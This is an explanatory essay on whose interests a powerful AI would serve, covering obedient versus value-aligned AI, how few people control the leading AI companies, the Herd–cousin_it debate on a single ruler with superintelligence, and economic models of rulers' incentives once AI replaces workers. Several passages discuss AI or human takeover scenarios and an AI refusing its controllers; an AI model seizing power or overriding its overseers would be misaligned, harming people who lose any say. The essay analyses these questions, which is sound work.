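# Whose interests a powerful AI serves: the size of the controlling group and the distribution of benefits

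## What it means for a powerful AI to serve someone

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that used to require human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. A powerful AI would do most such work at least as well as skilled people, with a very large number of copies running at once. Whoever directs it would command something like a huge workforce, and perhaps an army, that they never have to persuade. An AI could work exactly as its makers intended and still leave most people worse off, so the question of whose interests it would serve belongs to political theory and economics as much as to engineering.

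Power today is very uneven, but many people hold some of it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. Many people hold some power partly because large undertakings need a lot of workers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders have to convince those people that the work is good, or at least acceptable, which they wouldn't have to do with a workforce of AI systems.

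### Obedient and value-aligned AI

An obedient AI does what its controllers tell it to do, regardless of how it affects others. A value-aligned AI acts on moral or widely shared values and may refuse its controllers' instructions.

Suppose a minister uses an AI to run the state pension office. The minister tells it to look for technical faults in the paperwork of pensioners in districts that voted against the government, and to stop their payments. Every fault is real, and the law allows the office to suspend a faulty claim. An obedient AI stops the payments by evening, while a value-aligned AI refuses because the aim is to punish people for how they voted. Without the AI, the minister would have needed several hundred clerks to cooperate, and someone would probably have told a newspaper.

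An obedient AI would carry out a generous order as promptly as a harmful one, so if the minister ordered the office to double the poorest pensions, it would do so. The trouble for the pensioners is that they then depend entirely on the minister. With a value-aligned AI, they depend on whoever chose the values and on how well the training instilled them. If the values are bad, or the AI misapplies them, a well-meaning minister may be unable to overrule it, which is a decent reason to prefer obedience. Current products fall between the two, following most instructions and declining a few. People still disagree about which instructions an AI should decline, and in 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic went to court in a dispute that began over limits of this kind.

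### The controlling group

The controlling group is the people whose instructions or preferences a powerful AI acts on. A powerholder is a member of that group with an independent share of control over resources. An outsider is anyone affected by the AI who has no share in controlling it. Paying for a chatbot doesn't make someone a powerholder, since the customer gives instructions only within limits that the company sets and can change at any time.

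The size of a controlling group is easily confused with who its members are, what their characters are like, and how alike they are, but these are separate matters. Size matters partly because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a given rare trait, whether that is generosity to strangers or sadism. Suppose that one in a hundred of the people who might end up with power would spend heavily on the welfare of strangers. If a group has *n* members, each drawn independently, the probability that it contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for a single ruler, about 7% for a group of seven, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.9% for a thousand.

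The members of real groups aren't chosen independently of one another, though. A thousand early employees of one company, or a thousand officials of one party, chose each other partly for thinking alike, and may be no more varied than a few dozen strangers. People who reach the top also aren't a random sample of humanity in character. They may be more ruthless than average, better at keeping allies, or both.

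It also matters whether a member of the controlling group can act alone. One generous person among a thousand powerholders can do a great deal if they are free to use a thousandth of the world's resources as they choose, but may achieve nothing if the group decides everything by majority vote.

### Whose refusal could stop a decision

A headcount is therefore a rough guide at best. For any controlling group, it is more useful to ask who could stop a decision by refusing to cooperate.

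If one person commanded an obedient AI that did the jobs of officers and clerks, nobody else could block that person's orders by refusing to carry them out. Past dictators had to rely on people in those jobs, who could stall, leak or desert.

A company's leadership is perhaps a dozen people. A majority of the directors, or of the founders where they hold the votes, can block the chief executive. At present, people with no formal vote can sometimes do so too. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Two of the three directors behind the dismissal resigned. The staff had leverage largely because the company couldn't run without them, and I wouldn't expect them to keep it if their jobs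 were automated.

In a constitutional government, a legislature can withhold money, courts can strike down an order, and officials can decline to carry out an unlawful one. In a one-party state, a committee may be the only body that can block an order, even if the government employs just as many people. Obedient AI in the civil service would remove the officials' check in either system. Courts would keep their formal powers, but they would still need somebody to enforce their rulings.

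A company can have millions of shareholders, and anyone without shares is an outsider. But votes go with shares, and some shares carry many more votes than others, so a refusal counts only if it comes from whoever holds half the votes.

An electorate is larger again and gives each member the same vote. A majority can vote out a government, but only at elections, and 80,000 Hours warns that AI could change things too fast for infrequent elections to have much influence. A permanent minority can't stop anything by voting. Foreigners have no vote, however much the country's AI affects them.

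No institution yet gives control to all of humanity, and the effect of one would depend on its rules. If every decision needed unanimous consent, any one of eight billion people could block anything. Under majority rule, nearly four billion could be outvoted every time. Alternatively, each person could direct their own AI. There would then be no joint decision to block, and one person's refusal would not restrain a neighbour. Under any of these arrangements, animals and people not yet born would still be outside the controlling group.

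### What outsiders stand to gain or lose

Outsiders may do well in some ways and badly in others. The most obvious measure is their material standard of living, which includes income, housing, food and medicine. 80,000 Hours expects automation to shift income from workers to the owners of capital and, in extreme scenarios, to keep wages very low indefinitely. Most people would then live on whatever the owners, or governments that tax them, chose to pass on.

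Security from abuse is a separate matter. It means that nobody can imprison, hurt or humiliate a person and get away with it. A ruler's favourite may live in luxury without this security.

People under a kind ruler might be comfortable and safe but still have no say in decisions, and so no way to object if the ruler adopts a new ideology or hands power to a crueller successor. 80,000 Hours puts particular weight on the loss of a say, since it might last a very long time if people in power used their AI to entrench themselves.

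Finally, there is the long-run use of resources that nobody yet owns, mostly the matter and energy of space. These are so much greater than Earth's resources that a ruler could use a tiny fraction to give every living person a good life and use the rest for monuments. Someone who cares mainly about living standards could call that a triumph, but it might seem an enormous waste to someone who considers what else those resources could have supported.

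### Who controls the leading AI companies

At the end of 2026 formal control of the leading American AI companies rests with remarkably few people, through quite different arrangements.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the public did not get control. One special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide and has no claim on profits, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which draws on the company's stock-market filing. The seven co-founders own the company that holds this share and direct it by majority vote, so four of them can settle a matter. If no majority forms, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. All the public shareholders together have 49.9% of the vote, while Amazon and Google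 hold stock with no vote except where the law requires one. The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power, at about 3.2% of the ordinary shares each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of Anthropic's board. The trust has five seats, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 it had four trustees, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They would have to install directors willing to dismiss him.

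According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation owned only 26% of the shares, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. Almost all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the Group's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The Foundation has since reduced this overlap slightly by adding Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director with no vote on the Group's board.

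Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders but gives the public no vote. The board decides how to weigh these interests, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability points out in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

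Elsewhere, founders hold most of the votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they can defeat anything put to an ordinary shareholder vote, but if they disagree, the other shareholders decide. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, supports a shareholder proposal at Meta by quoting the company's warning to investors that Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes.

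SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, comes closest to control by one person. Musk had roughly 85% of the votes before SpaceX's stock-market listing, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. In its *S-1/A*, a filing for the listing, SpaceX told investors that Musk would control the election of the whole board afterwards.

The founders, trustees and foundation directors of all five companies total roughly two dozen people. Most made their careers in technology, though the OpenAI Foundation's board includes a retired general.

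Governments can delay AI companies' releases even though they own little of the companies. In July, Ziady (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that US government scrutiny had held up new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials had put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and the White House had asked OpenAI to limit a release to partners the government approved. OpenAI was also discussing a 5% stake for the government, possibly through a public wealth fund. The stake would bring in money, but officials could already delay a release without owning any shares.

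### Four views

None of this settles how outsiders would fare if the AI in question became powerful enough to make everyone else's cooperation unnecessary. There are four main views:

- A few rulers who are secure from rivals, and rich beyond any use they have for wealth, would share enough of it to make nearly everyone well off.
- Rulers look after the people they need, so once AI does the work and the fighting, everyone else should expect neglect or worse.
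- Thousands of powerholders would do better by outsiders than a handful, because some of the thousands will care about outsiders and have the means to act on it.
- A powerful AI should act on shared values and be able to refuse its controllers, so that outsiders don't depend on who those controllers turn out to be.

Much of the disagreement is over whether power, like goods, can become plentiful. A richer world could give everyone a better house, but it's much less clear that it could give everyone more power to resist everyone else. The other dispute is whether rulers whom no one can resist become more generous because they are secure, or less decent because they no longer fear resistance.

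## The view that a few secure rulers would share the wealth

Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, argues in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) that outsiders would probably do well under a single ruler whom nobody could overthrow. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at practically everything. Herd developed the case in a written debate with someone using the pseudonym cousin_it. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising in response to each other, and stopped after about ten rounds without reaching agreement.

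Herd argues that most people wish others more good than ill, and that past rulers were cruel mainly because they had rivals, feared for their lives, knew too little or needed something that their subjects had. In Herd's view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence, and no rival who had one, would have none of these reasons to be cruel. Looking after everyone would take almost none of the ruler's resources, so even slight goodwill would be enough to make the ruler do it. Herd adds that the ruler would probably become a better person over decades or centuries of safety.

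Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99% if one powerful person gained control and kept it for as long as they wanted. For the people most likely to get control, Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10%. These figures are guesses. Herd admits to being very uncertain, having spent limited time on the question, and having found almost no other close analysis of it. Herd's definition of a good outcome allows for a rough first few decades and a ruler who keeps a large part of the universe for pet projects.

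### How much goodwill would be enough

Herd calls a person basically good if their wish for others to do well outweighs any wish for others to suffer. The standard is low enough that someone who hardly thinks about strangers but gives a few dollars a year to charity would meet it. If that person had an obedient superintelligence, they could order it to make everyone's life better, choose from the options it offered and go back to what they were doing. Herd thinks that the great majority of people would meet the standard, including most people diagnosed with psychopathy, and that the powerful are only modestly worse than average.

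But the people who would seize this much power may not be typical even of powerful people. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) agrees that a world leader with very advanced technology would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone, but expects those willing to take over the world to be unusually self-obsessed and callous. Davidson also thinks humans are more likely than AIs to hurt others out of sadism or revenge and, on balance, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

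A commenter on Herd's essay objected that rulers don't have to be sadists to do terrible things. Many have tortured or raped because they got some profit or pleasure from it, which the commenter considers ordinary evil. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, since the superintelligence could outproduce everyone else. That answers only part of the objection, because unlimited wealth would remove the reason to work a labourer to death, but not sexual desire, hurt pride or the pleasure of giving orders. Herd expects a ruler who wasn't sadistic to prefer company that liked and respected them. That may be true of most people, but a ruler who was an exception could abuse people who had no way to fight back.

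### Competition, fear, ignorance and need

Rulers have always had rivals, and losing to one could mean torture and death for the ruler's whole family. Their advisers often told them what they wanted to hear. Herd gives the example of a Soviet regional party chief who promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He had so many animals slaughtered that output collapsed in later years, and then committed suicide. Rulers have also lived off their subjects. Russian nobles, for example, would have been much poorer without the labour of their serfs. Herd thinks sadism explains little of what the serfs suffered, but relied entirely on AI models for information about serfdom, which is weak support for a general claim about human nature.

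A loyal superintelligence could protect the ruler from rivals and perhaps from ageing, give honest advice, and produce whatever the ruler wanted without anyone else's labour.

Herd's list of causes omits ideology. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Herd thinks famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. Both claims could be true, because the fanaticism essay leaves accidental famines out of its count. But its reason for excluding them is a problem for Herd. As technology improves, people make fewer deadly mistakes, so a growing share of the remaining harm is intentional.

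The fanaticism essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14% of respondents thought that if there were no hell, people ought to build one where the wicked would suffer terribly without end, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25% gave all three answers. A survey answer has no consequences, and many of these people would probably recoil from giving the order. Still, someone could pass Herd's test by being kind to nearly everybody while wanting 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, to suffer forever.

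Even a ruler who meant well might have an ideology or religion to impose. In the debate, cousin_it suggested that such a ruler could put gay people through conversion therapy or try to remake the population to fit a political ideal. Herd expects basically good people to allow free speech and thought, and doubts that many could hold a grudge for centuries. Herd's argument is least convincing for fanatics, who regard doubt as evil and would want to lock in the values they already have.

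Not every ruler would want honest advice, either. According to cousin_it, rulers have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI. Herd thinks a superintelligence would be unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, because planning and inventing at that level require telling truth from fantasy. The ruler would therefore have to order the flattery and would remember doing so, whereas people who deceive themselves usually don't notice. But remembering might not help much, since plenty of people know they chose a newspaper because it agrees with them and believe it anyway. Herd also concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers and that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions.

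### What a small share would buy

A numerical example helps test the claim that generosity would be nearly free. The essayist L Rudolf L imagined American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to foreigners. Their wealth would have to grow roughly 70,000-fold, or double about 16 times, before that 1% could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth.

The number of doublings, *n*, is

*n* = log₂(*N* × *G* ÷ (*s* × *W*))

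where *N* is the number of recipients, *G* the gift to each, *s* the share that the owners give away and *W* their wealth at the start. L Rudolf L's figures imply a starting wealth of about $6 trillion. Giving $500,000 each to eight billion people would cost $4 quadrillion, while 1% of $6 trillion is $60 billion. The cost is therefore about 67,000 times what the owners could give at the start, and it takes 16 doublings to close that gap.

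At the start, the 1% would come to $7.50 per person. It would be $7,680 after 10 doublings and about $490,000 after 16. Those 16 doublings would take eight years if wealth doubled every six months, but about 375 years if it grew 3% a year.

If wealth grows fast enough, the share that owners give away matters little. Owners who gave away a millionth of their wealth instead of a hundredth would need only about 13 more doublings to give the same amount, which would take less than seven years if wealth doubled every six months. This is why Herd puts more weight on whether a ruler has any goodwill at all than on how much.

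The calculation assumes that growth makes the things people need more plentiful. If robots became 70,000 times cheaper and land didn't, $500,000 might not buy much of a home. It also assumes that the owners don't have to spend everything competing with one another, though cousin_it thinks they would have to. People who had lost their wages would also have to live through the early doublings, when the 1% is worth very little. L Rudolf L warned that people might not even have material comfort if growth were slower, or if most of them lost their power along the way.

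The 1% is also less dependable with one ruler than with hundreds of billionaires. Among hundreds, a few generous people can make up for the rest. A single ruler might give 1% or nothing, and could stop at any time.

A person given $500,000 would also have no protection from whoever gave it to them. As cousin_it pointed out in an earlier discussion, powerful people have urges besides charity, and some will also want to dominate others. A ruler who could make everyone rich with a tiny share of their wealth could also pay for an enormous amount of cruelty with a tiny share, and might well do both.

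The share also might not go to existing people. In the debate, cousin_it suggested that a ruler with wealth to spare for favourite creatures might create new ones, or pick out a few existing people and discard the rest. There would be enough wealth for everyone, so the ruler would gain almost nothing by getting rid of anybody. But the ruler might lose interest in the old population, who would have no way to regain that interest.

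### Whether secure power improves people

Herd thinks that competing for power corrupts people and that secure power "purifies" them. On this view, character depends heavily on circumstances and changes more over a lifetime than people usually assume. A ruler whom nobody could harm would have little use for suspicion or aggression. They would still hear critics call them a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask the superintelligence whether the critics had a point. Most people would also rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy. Herd expects that most rulers, after long reflection, would settle on something like freedom and well-being for everybody else, plus a generous reserve for themselves.

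Herd uses "purify" narrowly, to mean that the ruler's beliefs and values would become more consistent with one another. This would improve a ruler whose values were good on balance, but make one whose values were cruel on balance more thoroughly cruel. The support from psychology is indirect, as Herd says, because nobody has ever held power this secure.

Comfort might make the ruler complacent. One commenter on the debate argued that people often improve because something has gone wrong and forced them to, and compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask an AI for. That child probably wouldn't become the best person they could be. A bored or discontented ruler could ask for a better distraction. Even a ruler who did want to improve would be relying on the AI's idea of improvement, and the AI might steer them towards Confucianism or Scientology as easily as towards the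 outlook that Herd expects.

Herd replied that rulers wouldn't need to change their values, because average human goodwill would produce good results once backed by great power and intelligence. On this view, self-improvement would help but isn't necessary, so the argument depends on how much goodwill the ruler has at the start.

Time may not help as much as Herd hopes. Someone who rules for centuries has many chances to reconsider, but also many chances to do something irreversible, such as altering their own mind so that their values can never change. Suppose that each year a ruler has a probability *p* of a lasting change of heart and a probability *q* of taking a step that rules one out forever, and that both can't happen in the same year. The probability that the change of heart comes first is then *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*). If *p* is 1% and *q* is 2%, that's one in three, however long the reign.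 Herd expects few rulers to fix their values permanently, because that would mean giving up freedom. But a ruler's values could become almost as fixed without any decision to fix them, if the ruler spent all their time with hand-picked admirers or artificial companions.

### One superintelligence or many

Herd claims only that a single ruler, though not necessarily safe, would be better than the likely alternative, in which many people each control an AI that can build stronger AI and invent new weapons. The argument doesn't apply to current AI. Herd thinks wide access to today's models, and probably to the next generation of open ones, makes the world safer.

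The more people there are with independent control of such an AI, the more likely it is that one of them wants to do terrible harm. If one person in a million would, there are 8,000 of them in a world of eight billion. Defenders would have to stop every new kind of attack, because an attacker would need only one that worked. Herd's earlier essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. The chance to punish a betrayal later helps keep the peace among people who expect to meet again. Here the first successful attacker might leave nobody able to retaliate, so even peaceful people would have a reason to strike before someone else did.

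Governments could try to prevent attacks by monitoring everyone's computers and factories. But whoever ran that surveillance would have the kind of concentrated power that people had hoped to avoid by spreading AI out.

One commenter on the earlier essay argued that if striking first wins, whoever builds the first such AI should be able to stop everyone else from building one, so the contest among many never starts. Herd answered that this might work but still be very bloody, and that the people in charge might delay until it would be even bloodier. Other commenters doubted that attackers have the advantage in most fields, or expected superhuman advisers to see the disaster coming and suggest a way to cooperate. Herd concluded that a handful of governments, each with its own AI, could probably coexist, though not indefinitely.

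In the debate, cousin_it mainly replied that defences advance too. AI that helps an attacker also helps everyone else prepare, and a strong state with a stronger AI can detect and stop the largest threats. Ordinary people would mostly use their own AI for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to the powerful. In the same reply, cousin_it accepted that there may be exceptions but argued that the danger from unchecked rulers is much more certain.

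Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar case in 2025 in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the world. He wanted defences that "armor the sheep" more than ones that hunt down the wolves. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agreed that armour is better where it's available, but argued that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He also feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. Davidson, in the same discussion, thought a six-month lag would matter less, because both a takeover and the physical defences against it would take years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, objected that people often don't build the defences they could, and that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive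 investment in them.

Defences improve, so a large number of potential attackers doesn't by itself prove Herd right. But cousin_it's argument depends on defences arriving in time for every serious threat, and partly on a strong state to provide them. As Herd points out, anyone who can block any attack by weaker AIs can probably overpower the owners of those AIs. The owners would have less protection from their rulers than cousin_it hopes, though they might still make oppression harder.

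Herd prefers concentration partly because each additional project to build superintelligence is another chance of producing one that obeys nobody, even if no one involved is malicious. Without that risk, Herd would be undecided between concentration and proliferation.

### Why a small group may be safer than one person

Herd writes about a single ruler for simplicity, but thinks a small cooperative group in control of one superintelligence would probably be safer, because a single terrible person would be less likely to have full control. Suppose one candidate in twenty is terrible, so a single ruler has a 5% chance of being terrible. If seven people, each drawn independently, decide everything by majority vote, the chance that most of them are terrible is about 0.02%. If the seven instead divide the world and each rule a part alone, the chance that at least one part has a terrible ruler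 is about 30%.

The benefit would be smaller in a like-minded group and could vanish if the members started scheming against one another, so Herd requires that the AI reliably prevent anyone from gaining by a power struggle. Herd would also like the group to take its direction from the public. Herd thinks several rulers who each had their own AI would be much more dangerous, because fear and competition would return. Here cousin_it is equally pessimistic and expects the rulers who care least about ordinary people to win.

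Neither cousin_it nor Herd wants a few rulers with obedient AI, or a world in which everyone has an AI that could take over. Herd later said that the two had been making separate points more than disagreeing. Given the choice, cousin_it would rather that nobody built powerful AI, or that it acted on human morality instead of obeying a particular person. Herd would also prefer people to wait until they have better plans, but doubts that developers will, and thinks obedient AI is more likely to come first than value-aligned AI. In that case, the only choice left may be between few controllers and many.

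## The view that rulers look after only the people they need

Herd's case for a secure ruler depends on goodwill. A long tradition in economics and political science assumes instead that rulers mainly want to stay in power and have more to spend. Such rulers have still built roads, kept the peace and paid for schools, because they needed taxes, soldiers and supporters. If that need is the main reason rulers have looked after anyone, outsiders could lose a great deal once AI does the work and the fighting.

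### Why a selfish ruler protects taxpayers

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army to suppress bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson explained why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. People then stop producing things worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more over the years by taking only part of each harvest. He also gains from anything that makes his subjects more productive. Olson called a ruler's stake in the output of the whole society an encompassing interest. The larger the stake, the more the ruler loses by taking too much.

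McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Suppose a ruling group earns a fraction *F* of all market income, whether from work or property. It taxes everyone, itself included, at a rate *t*, and keeps whatever it doesn't spend on public goods. Leaving public goods aside, the group chooses *t* to maximise

(*F* + (1 − *F*)*t*) × *r*(*t*)

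The bracket is the group's share of output, which is the fraction *F* that it earns plus the tax on what everybody else earns. The group's own tax is not subtracted because it comes back to the group. People work and invest less when they keep less of what they earn, and *r*(*t*) is the fraction of potential output that they still produce at tax rate *t*.

In the simplest case, *r*(*t*) = 1 − *t*, so a 10% tax reduces output by 10%. The best tax rate for the ruling group is then (1 − 2*F*) ÷ (2(1 − *F*)), or zero once *F* reaches a half. The tax shrinks an outsider's income to a fraction 1 − *t* of what they could have earned untaxed, and they keep a fraction 1 − *t* of that, which leaves them with (1 − *t*)² of their untaxed income.

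An autocrat who earns nothing in the market (*F* = 0) sets a tax of 50%, which leaves outsiders with 25% of their potential income. A group that earns 30% of market income sets a tax of about 29%, which leaves outsiders with 51%. A group that earns half or more sets no tax, so outsiders keep 100%. This group is as selfish as the autocrat, but a tax would cost it more in lost earnings than it would bring in.

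In the full model, the government still needs taxes to pay for public goods. McGuire and Olson proved that a majority with a large enough share of market income would tax only for that purpose and would provide the ideal amount of public goods. A ruler or group with a smaller share would provide less. Olson calculated that an autocrat who receives a third of any increase in national income will stop spending on public goods once another dollar would add less than three dollars to that income. He thought a typical American lobby represented less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it would have reason to seek favours until they cost society a hundred times what its members gained.

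The protection depends on everyone paying the same tax rate. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, considered a ruling group that can tax some of the people within its borders, such as an ethnic minority, separately, as if they were a colony. The group taxes them at the rate an autocrat would, however much the group itself earns, and provides them with fewer public goods. In the simple case above, a group earning half of all income would tax outsiders at 50% instead of zero, and the outsiders would keep 25% of their potential income instead of all of it. Many governments have lacked the information to tax groups separately, but a government whose AI handled everybody's accounts would have it.

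The ruler also has to expect to stay in power for a while. A ruler who may be gone in a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, so Olson thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". Olson agrees with Herd that security makes rulers behave better, but Olson's reason holds only while future harvests depend on the subjects. Olson also doubted that rulers run out of uses for wealth, and thought palaces cost little compared with the pursuit of military power, prestige and territory.

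An autocrat may still provide more public goods than a perfectly representative government would. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, showed that this can happen when heavy taxes make people work longer to recover lost income. But the extra output goes to the autocrat, and the subjects are no better off for working longer.

### If outsiders' work stops mattering

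McGuire and Olson assumed that output depends on people having a reason to work. It is easy to extend their model to a society in which it doesn't, though the following calculation is not theirs. Let *e* be the fraction of output that would disappear under a 100% tax, so that *r*(*t*) = 1 − *et*. In the original example *e* is 1, because nobody works for nothing. As AI takes over more of the work, *e* falls towards zero. The best tax for the ruling group becomes

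*t* = 1 ÷ (2*e*) − *F* ÷ (2(1 − *F*))

or 100% if the formula gives more than that.

| Ruling group's share of market income | Full tax would end all output (*e* = 1) | Full tax would halve output (*e* = ½) | Full tax would not affect output (*e* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Tax 50%, outsiders keep 25% | Tax 100%, outsiders keep nothing | Tax 100%, outsiders keep nothing |
| 30% | Tax 29%, outsiders keep 51% | Tax 79%, outsiders keep 13% | Tax 100%, outsiders keep nothing |
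| 50% | No tax, outsiders keep 100% | Tax 50%, outsiders keep 38% | Tax 100%, outsiders keep nothing |

When *e* is zero, the ruling group's income is *F* + (1 − *F*)*t*, which rises with *t* for any *F* below 1. Even a group that already earned 99% of all income would do best by taking the last 1%. The group's large stake in the economy no longer protects people outside it, so people are protected only if they belong to the group.

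Outsiders also lose their protection well before automation is complete. Once a full tax would reduce output by only a third, even a group earning half of all income would take everything. Outsiders could therefore still be contributing a good deal to output when the ruling group no longer gained by leaving them a reason to work.

By then outsiders might earn little, but they would still own houses, land, savings and shares, and they would still use land and energy that the ruling group could put to other purposes. A group that wanted as much as possible would have a reason to take those too.

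The model leaves out goodwill, and a ruler who cared even a little about outsiders might stop short of 100%. Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since slave owners needed their slaves. Herd is right that a ruler with AI would have no reason to work anybody to death, but a selfish ruler who no longer needed people's work would also lose the main motive for restraint.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

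Rulers need people's support as well as their taxes. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) sets out selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of helping to choose the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens, and the winning coalition is roughly a majority of voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the winning coalition its central committee.

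Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides, derives the choice from a simple version of the theory. Suppose a public good is worth 1 to each citizen and costs *p* in total, and a leader has *D* to spend on keeping a coalition of *W* people loyal. If the leader spends it all on private goods, each member gets *D* ÷ *W*. If the leader buys the public good and splits the rest, each member gets (*D* − *p*) ÷ *W* + 1. The public good is the better offer only if *p* is smaller than *W*.

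This rule doesn't depend on the number of citizens outside the coalition. Suppose a country has a million people, and a water system would cost 10,000 and be worth 1 to each of them, so that its total benefit is a hundred times its cost. With a coalition of 500, the leader could spend the same money on giving each supporter 20 in cash, so the country goes without the water system. With a coalition of 50,000, the cash would come to only 0.2 each, so the leader builds the system and everybody gets clean water.

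The size of the selectorate, *S*, affects how much loyalty costs. A challenger can't credibly promise anyone a place in the new coalition, so each member of the selectorate has only a *W* in *S* chance of getting one. Suppose the leader of the same country has a budget of a million and needs 500 supporters. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, a supporter who defects has an even chance of being in the next coalition, and the leader has to spend half the budget to keep the supporters loyal. If it has 100,000, the leader can keep them loyal for about 5,450 and keep the rest. Drawing a small coalition from a large pool of replaceable people is therefore very good for the leader but very bad for nearly everyone else.

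AI that replaced soldiers, police and officials would shrink the coalition. If the coalition shrank to the ruler alone, *W* would be 1, and a selfish ruler would buy only the public goods they wanted for their own use. Some of these might help outsiders by accident. For example, a ruler who wanted to avoid an infectious disease might pay to eradicate it.

This view depends heavily on the assumption that rulers are selfish. Suppose the sole ruler counts each stranger's benefit as a fraction *a* of their own. The water system is then worth 1 + 999,999*a* to the ruler, who will pay for it if *a* is more than about 1%. That is a modest amount of concern, but not a trivial one, since plenty of people who could spend $1 to give a stranger $100 worth of benefit don't. A ruler to whom a dollar meant almost nothing would need much less concern, which is why Herd and selectorate theorists can start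 from similar arithmetic and reach opposite conclusions.

### How well the theory has done

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues tested the theory by comparing countries over long periods. They couldn't measure the size of coalitions directly, so they built a five-point index from factors such as whether the regime was military and how open the competition for the top office was. Governments with larger coalitions by this measure tended to provide more public goods.

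Democracies score highly on almost any index of this kind, so some other feature of democracy, such as a free press, might have produced the result. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, objected that the original tests had controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that coalition size couldn't predict, and so credited coalition size with everything the two measures had in common. When they corrected for this, many of the results no longer held.

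The theory's proponents accepted the point about method and ran new tests. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow and colleagues reported that coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson criticised the theory's usefulness for autocracies, partly because the standard measures are poor at distinguishing one autocracy from another. That weakness is serious here because the question is what happens among regimes with small coalitions. Research on democratisation finds that countries that become democratic tend to collect more tax as a share of national income, but that inequality doesn't reliably fall.

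The evidence supports the claim that rulers who depend on broader coalitions usually provide more public goods, though it's hard to separate the effect of coalition size from that of other features of democracy. The evidence can't show what a ruler with no coalition would do, because every ruler in the data needed someone's support. Rulers of oil-rich states come closer to that case because they need few taxpayers, but they still need soldiers.

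### Paying people off or holding them down

Rulers may look after even people they don't need, to avoid a revolt. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models how long that reason would last. In the model, workers live on wages and owners live on the income from machines. If the workers revolt successfully, the owners lose everything.

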